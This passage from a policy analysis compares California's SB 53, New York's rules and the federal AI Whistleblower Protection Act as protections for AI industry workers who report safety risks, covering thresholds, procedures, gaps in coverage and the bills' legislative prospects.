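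The state can also fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower protections. A company at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about eleven minutes. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53's transparency rules, so a company risks a much smaller fine for retaliating against an employee who reports a missing document than for failing to publish it. An employee's lawsuit is therefore a stronger deterrent than the fine.

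### What the late amendments changed

Wiener's final amendments appeared on 5 September 2025, a little over three weeks before Newsom signed the bill. The same committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists what had changed since it approved the bill in July. The main changes that affected whistleblowers were these:

| | Bill in summer 2025 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
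| Who can report a danger that breaks no law | Employees and contractors; developers could not use contracts to silence outside evaluators | Only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Deaths or serious injuries feared | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| How the harm must arise | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
| Cyberattacks | Any that a model conducts or assists | Only those without meaningful human oversight |
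| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Largest fine for breaking the transparency rules | $10 million | $1 million |

One change to the bill, halving the casualty threshold, helped whistleblowers by making more dangers reportable. Most of the other changes hurt them, including some that did not concern whistleblowing. Employees may report any violation of SB 53, so each time legislators removed a duty, they also removed a violation that employees could have reported.

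Removing protections for contractors and evaluators probably weakened the bill most. AI companies often hire outsiders to attack their models in search of weaknesses and to test them for dangerous abilities. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that independent evaluators are best placed to oversee models because they don't share employees' conflicts of interest. Yet a company can use an NDA to stop an evaluator from telling a regulator about a catastrophic risk. A contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that she is an employee, but she would have to decide whether to report without knowing if the court would agree.

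Nobody has fully explained who asked for these cuts. Wiener told San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall the details, his office declined to name the people involved, and the Senate withheld its records of direct communications with him. In July, he had told legislators that after the SB 1047 veto he needed to make sure the governor's administration would support the new bill (CalMatters' transcript of the July hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Adam Billen of Encode testified in September that the final amendments came from negotiations with the administration and "stakeholders" (CalMatters' transcript of the September hearing, same title, 2025).

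Sunny Gandhi, also of Encode, defended the result, telling the Public Press that if too many people had access to the protections, many more might use them unfairly against companies, and that the sponsors took the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. Protecting trade secrets is a reason to limit where people can send their reports, which SB 53 already does. It is a weaker reason to exclude contractors, because an evaluator who reports confidentially to the attorney general exposes no more secrets than an employee who does the same.

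### How much the limits matter

The casualty threshold is hard to defend. As LawAI notes, a covered employee who expects 49 deaths apparently has no right to report a danger that breaks no law, and no other American law that protects reports of danger sets such a high threshold. More importantly, nobody can reliably estimate casualties from a new technology. An employee needs reasonable cause, not proof, but she still has to judge whether a court would accept her estimate, and a cautious person may decide to say nothing.

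The single-incident rule excludes harms that build up over time, so a model that seemed likely to cause hundreds of deaths at different times and in different ways might not count as a catastrophic risk. A huge cyberattack also would not count if a person directed the model, although criminals and hostile governments may well use models this way. The July version would have covered both cases more readily.

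The definition of a covered employee is also unclear. It could include anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights, or only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide. Until then, an employee in doubt is safer reporting a violation of SB 53, if she can identify one, because then it doesn't matter whether she is covered.

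The agencies that receive the reports may also be unable to do much about them. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its practices. No federal agency has established authority over these risks. So even if a covered employee makes a correct and fully protected report of a catastrophic risk, California might have no legal way to stop the company.

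A further difficulty is California's lack of AI expertise. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by AIWI, Koch's organisation, in which every respondent from a frontier company had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. They don't say how many people answered. They hope SB 53 will force the state to build that expertise, and report that the attorney general's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert. One expert is a start, but might struggle to assess a claim about a model's abilities if a company with hundreds of researchers disputed it.

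Ganz and Koch's deeper objection is that SB 53 puts the heaviest responsibility on employees. Developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments, but they don't have to tell the state about a specific new danger in a released model until it has caused harm. An employee who knows of the danger has to decide whether to risk a career by reporting it. Ganz and Koch still say California should celebrate the law, because before 2026 the same employee could have been fired for that report. The critics show that SB 53 protects far fewer people and reports than it could have, but every employee it covers has at least as much protection as before, because section 1107.1 expressly leaves section 1102.5 in place.

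### The first year, and New York

LawAI found in January 2026 that OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers, and that only OpenAI was known to be a large frontier developer. The list may have been incomplete even then, because it depends on what companies disclose about the computing power they use. Anthropic, for example, had described itself as one of the developers the bill would govern when it wrote in support of SB 53. The list has probably grown since, because developers have kept using more computing power to train their models.

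Starting on 1 January 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised totals of whistleblower reports. The whistleblower reports themselves are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders have had no official way to count them during 2026. A low total would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that companies had behaved well, that they had fixed problems raised internally, or that employees did not trust the law.

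SB 53 lets California employees report catastrophic risks to the attorney general through an existing whistleblower hotline. LawAI criticises the state's external reporting channels for guaranteeing neither anonymity nor confidentiality. But according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the law behind the hotline does require officials to keep a caller's identity confidential, though only during their initial review.

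New York made a more direct appeal to AI workers in September 2026, with a portal for their reports. Its AI safety law, the RAISE Act, leaves whistleblowers to the state's general statute, which uses the "substantial and specific danger" test. That statute has no threshold of 50 casualties, and LawAI notes that it covers contractors as well as employees. A contractor who finds that a model could help someone poison 20 people can therefore report it with protection in New York, but cannot rely on SB 53 in San Francisco.

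## What would the federal bill add, and where does it stand?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect that contractor in every state. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025. It would be the first federal whistleblower law written for people who work on AI, and it has no casualty threshold. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed it.

### Who may report what

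The original text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Luskin reads it the same way in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, but Sayidali and colleagues say a later version added contractors.

The federal bill defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays a covered worker. SB 53 applies only to companies that train the largest models, but the federal bill would also apply to a start-up that builds on another company's model or a hospital that uses AI to read scans. The federal bill excludes common products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors.

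These workers could report three kinds of problem:

- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign government, steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI.

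The worker needs only a reasonable belief that the problem exists. For a security lapse, she doesn't have to show that anyone has stolen anything or that a theft would be dangerous.

The bill would protect an employee who reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect reports inside the company to a supervisor, or to a colleague who the employee reasonably believes can investigate or act. It does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR, so it would probably not have helped the researcher who says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR.

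Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis published by AIWI, that the bill doesn't cover violations of state law, although states have passed most of the rules on frontier AI. This matters less in California, where section 1102.5 already protects employees who report a breach of SB 53. An employee in a state without such a statute would have to show that the breach also violated federal law or involved one of the dangers the bill covers.

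### From the Labor Department to federal court

Suppose a company fires a tester after she warns a regulator. Under the bill, she would have to complain to the Secretary of Labor before she could go to court. The department would follow the procedure Congress created for aviation whistleblowers, which gives her 90 days from the firing to file. She would have to show that her report contributed to the firing, and the burden of proof would then shift to the company, as it does under SB 53.

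If the department hasn't issued a final decision within 180 days, and she didn't cause the delay in bad faith, she can sue in federal district court. Either side can ask for a jury. The bill sets limits of six years from the retaliation and three years from when she learned, or should have learned, the key facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. It doesn't specify which of the first two limits applies. Gitau and colleagues assume the later one does, which is sensible because a ten-year limit would be pointless if every claim expired after six. But these long periods won't help someone who misses the 90-day deadline for the first complaint.

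An employee who wins under the federal bill gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal fees. SB 53 is less specific about money, but it lets an employee go directly to court and ask for an early injunction, which the federal bill doesn't mention. Six months is a long wait for someone whose visa depends on the job. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such a worker stay and work in the country while her complaint is pending, for up to two years at a time.

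No contract, company policy or condition of employment could waive these rights. Even if the tester had signed an exit agreement promising never to report the company, she could still report it and bring her claim. The company also couldn't force her into arbitration, where an arbitrator replaces the judge and jury. Many employers require arbitration, which keeps disputes out of public view.

Bullock and Arnold think the ban on waivers clearly settles the problem of NDAs, but trade secrets may still be a problem. S. 1792 protects only a "lawful act" of reporting and doesn't mention trade secrets, while the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act covers only reports of suspected lawbreaking. A company could argue that a tester who gave the government trade secrets about a danger that broke no law had acted unlawfully and so wasn't protected. A court might well reject that argument because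 it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but Congress could rule it out by adding one sentence to the bill.

### One employee under three laws

Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case shows how much the wording of these laws matters. A company finds that its new model can carry out cyberattacks, adds weak safeguards and publicly misstates the test results. The testers believe such attacks could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. An employee who knows the real results confidentially reports them to a government agency.

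Protection under California's general law, section 1102.5, depends on whether the employee had reasonable cause to think she was reporting a violation of the law. Ignoring the danger may not be illegal, so her best hope is to base her claim on the company's false statement. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If the company denied that its model could do harm on that scale, and she had reasonable cause to think it could, for example by cutting power to hospitals, section 1102.5 protects her. If the company misstated only a smaller risk, she would need to find another law that it broke, such as SB 53's requirement that large developers follow their own published frameworks.

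SB 53 also protects some reports of danger where the company has broken no law, but it probably doesn't protect her. As a safety tester, she is probably a covered employee, but the danger must be a "catastrophic risk". Tens of millions of dollars is less than a tenth of the threshold for damage, so she would have to argue that the threat to infrastructure could kill or seriously hurt more than 50 people. Even then, SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and a criminal might be directing this one.

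The federal bill would probably protect her. The deciding question is whether there is a "substantial and specific danger", and her test results show particular attacks that the model can carry out. The bill doesn't require her to estimate deaths or meet a minimum dollar amount. The company's best defence would be that it responded by adding safeguards.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond" from the bill. They worry that a whistleblower would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any cosmetic measure. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, and federal employees have had the "substantial and specific danger" test for decades without having to show a failure to respond. Gitau and colleagues somewhat overstate the burden, because the bill requires only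 a reasonable belief. In the hypothetical case, the employee's coworkers also think the safeguards are weak, which makes her belief easier to defend. But an employee who calls the government on the day she finds a danger, before the company has had time to respond, might not be protected. The government would want to hear from her that early, which is a good reason to delete the words.

### What the bill leaves out

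Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but identify three gaps. One is that companies could still ask employees to sign agreements that seem to forbid reporting, because the bill would only stop companies from enforcing them against whistleblowers. According to Sayidali and colleagues, a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that sweeping NDAs discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced.

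Sayidali and colleagues propose copying the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which makes it illegal to impose an agreement that impedes reports to the SEC, even if it silences no one. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. Sayidali and colleagues concede that companies keep writing these agreements, so the rule has not solved the problem even in finance. The rule also depends on the SEC to enforce it, whereas S. 1792 relies on complaints from individual workers, so Congress would need to give some agency the job of policing contracts.

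The second gap is outside testers whom the AI company doesn't pay. Academics and volunteers often look for weaknesses in models, using access that the company can withdraw. Researchers at some independent evaluation organisations also test models through unpaid partnerships. Because their employer is the evaluation organisation, the bill wouldn't stop the AI company from withdrawing their access if they reported it. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement with the company. That would cover most invited evaluators, but not people who test public models on their own initiative. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to lose access, so a court would have to determine the company's real motive.

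Grassley has dealt with a similar gap before. He helped write the whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies. He and Senator Patrick Leahy later complained that the Labor Department read the law so narrowly that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases were dismissed, many because the whistleblower worked for a subsidiary. Congress fixed the wording in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that the law also protected employees of a public company's contractors. A clear definition in the AI bill could prevent years of similar disputes.

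The third gap is equity, which Kokotajlo risked when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. The bill lists firing, demotion, suspension, threats, blacklisting and harassment as retaliation, but not cancelling an employee's shares or blocking their sale. Its general ban on discrimination "in any other manner" might cover both. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably lets a whistleblower recover vested equity and count unvested equity as lost pay, but courts have often treated the value of such equity as speculative.

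Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court doubled only the cash part, the engineer would get roughly one normal year's total pay for each year out of work, and nothing for shares that had built up earlier. Sayidali and colleagues would add a sentence naming the loss of equity as retaliation. This would cost an honest company nothing, and this gap seems the easiest of the three to close.

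Gitau and colleagues also propose much larger changes to the bill: fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, prison terms for managers who retaliate, and protection for whistleblowers who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. The last of these reverses what two of the co-authors, Koch and Ganz, advised in their guide for legislators, and it could lose the bill the support of people like Dean Ball.

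### The sponsors and the price of a larger deal

The bill's six original Senate sponsors were three Republicans (Chuck Grassley, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley) and three Democrats (Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz). Two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, sponsored the House companion, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Coons's office. According to Grassley's office, 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center and the Secure AI Project, later endorsed the bill in a letter to Senator Bill Cassidy, whose committee is responsible for it. The groups argued that AI insiders had often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

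Obernolte's support is the most telling because, as Bullock and Arnold note, he led the push in 2025 for preemption, meaning that a federal law would override state laws on the same matter. The plan would have suspended most state AI laws for ten years, and the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In the same months, Obernolte sponsored a federal ban on retaliation. The two positions are compatible because S. 1792 contains no preemption clause and gives companies one national rule about retaliation.

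Obernolte has since combined whistleblower protection and preemption in one proposal. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo outside audits. In return, it would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model.

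The draft's whistleblower section protects only employees who report violations of federal law, and is much weaker than the bill Obernolte sponsored a year earlier. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the lack of effective protection a serious defect and says the section adds little, since state laws, including California's, already protect such reports. Trahan's office has signalled that it may fix this. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that the draft also lacks SB 53's requirement for an anonymous internal reporting channel.

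Preemption could make this worse for employees in California. Section 1102.5 would survive because the draft exempts laws that apply generally. SB 53 would probably lose its rules on frameworks and incident reports, but the draft would replace them with federal rules, and employees could report violations of those. It is less clear whether SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk would survive. A court might leave it alone because it governs how a company treats its staff, not how it trains a model. But Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, and a company could argue that this one exists to regulate frontier development. If a court accepted that argument, a Californian who reported a legal but catastrophic danger would lose her current protection, and the draft as written would not replace it.

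### Why has it not passed?

The Senate bill made no visible progress in its first year. In May 2026, Bill Sponsor's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), still listed the bill's introduction as the latest action. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the bill went to Cassidy's Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, so Grassley could not schedule a committee vote on it.

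In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of getting a vote.

The defence bill then ran into disputes unrelated to AI. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July to protest the war in Iran, according to Lee (2026) in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. The House passed its own version the following week by 216 votes to 212, under a rule that tied it to a disputed voter identification bill. President Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until that bill reached him. As of mid-October, only a committee had approved the Senate's version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National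 Defense Authorization*. The AI protections can become law by this route only if the final text includes them.

These disputes explain the amendment's troubles since July, but not why the original bill sat in committee for a year before that. Competition for time may be part of the reason. By September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). That month Hawley, a sponsor of the whistleblower bill, was pressing congressional leaders for a vote on a different AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Members may also see little urgency in a modest measure that nobody opposes, but this is conjecture.

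Companies may also be opposing the federal bill quietly. Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial industry resistance in mid-2025 but warned that it might come later. In California, trade groups attacked SB 53's whistleblower provisions only after the bill had grown much larger. The federal bill may not have come close enough to passing to provoke the same reaction. So the lack of open opposition is weak evidence that companies accept the bill, and there is no direct evidence that they have blocked it.

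A third possibility is that supporters of preemption prefer to save a popular measure for a larger package. Obernolte's role in both proposals fits that theory, but it also fits a simpler one, that he supports whistleblower protection and included what he could get into a compromise. The weak wording of the draft's section counts somewhat against the first theory, because it removes much of the measure's appeal to Democrats.

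This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. Unless the protections become law by then, through the defence bill or another route, Grassley and Obernolte would have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, and the committees would start over.
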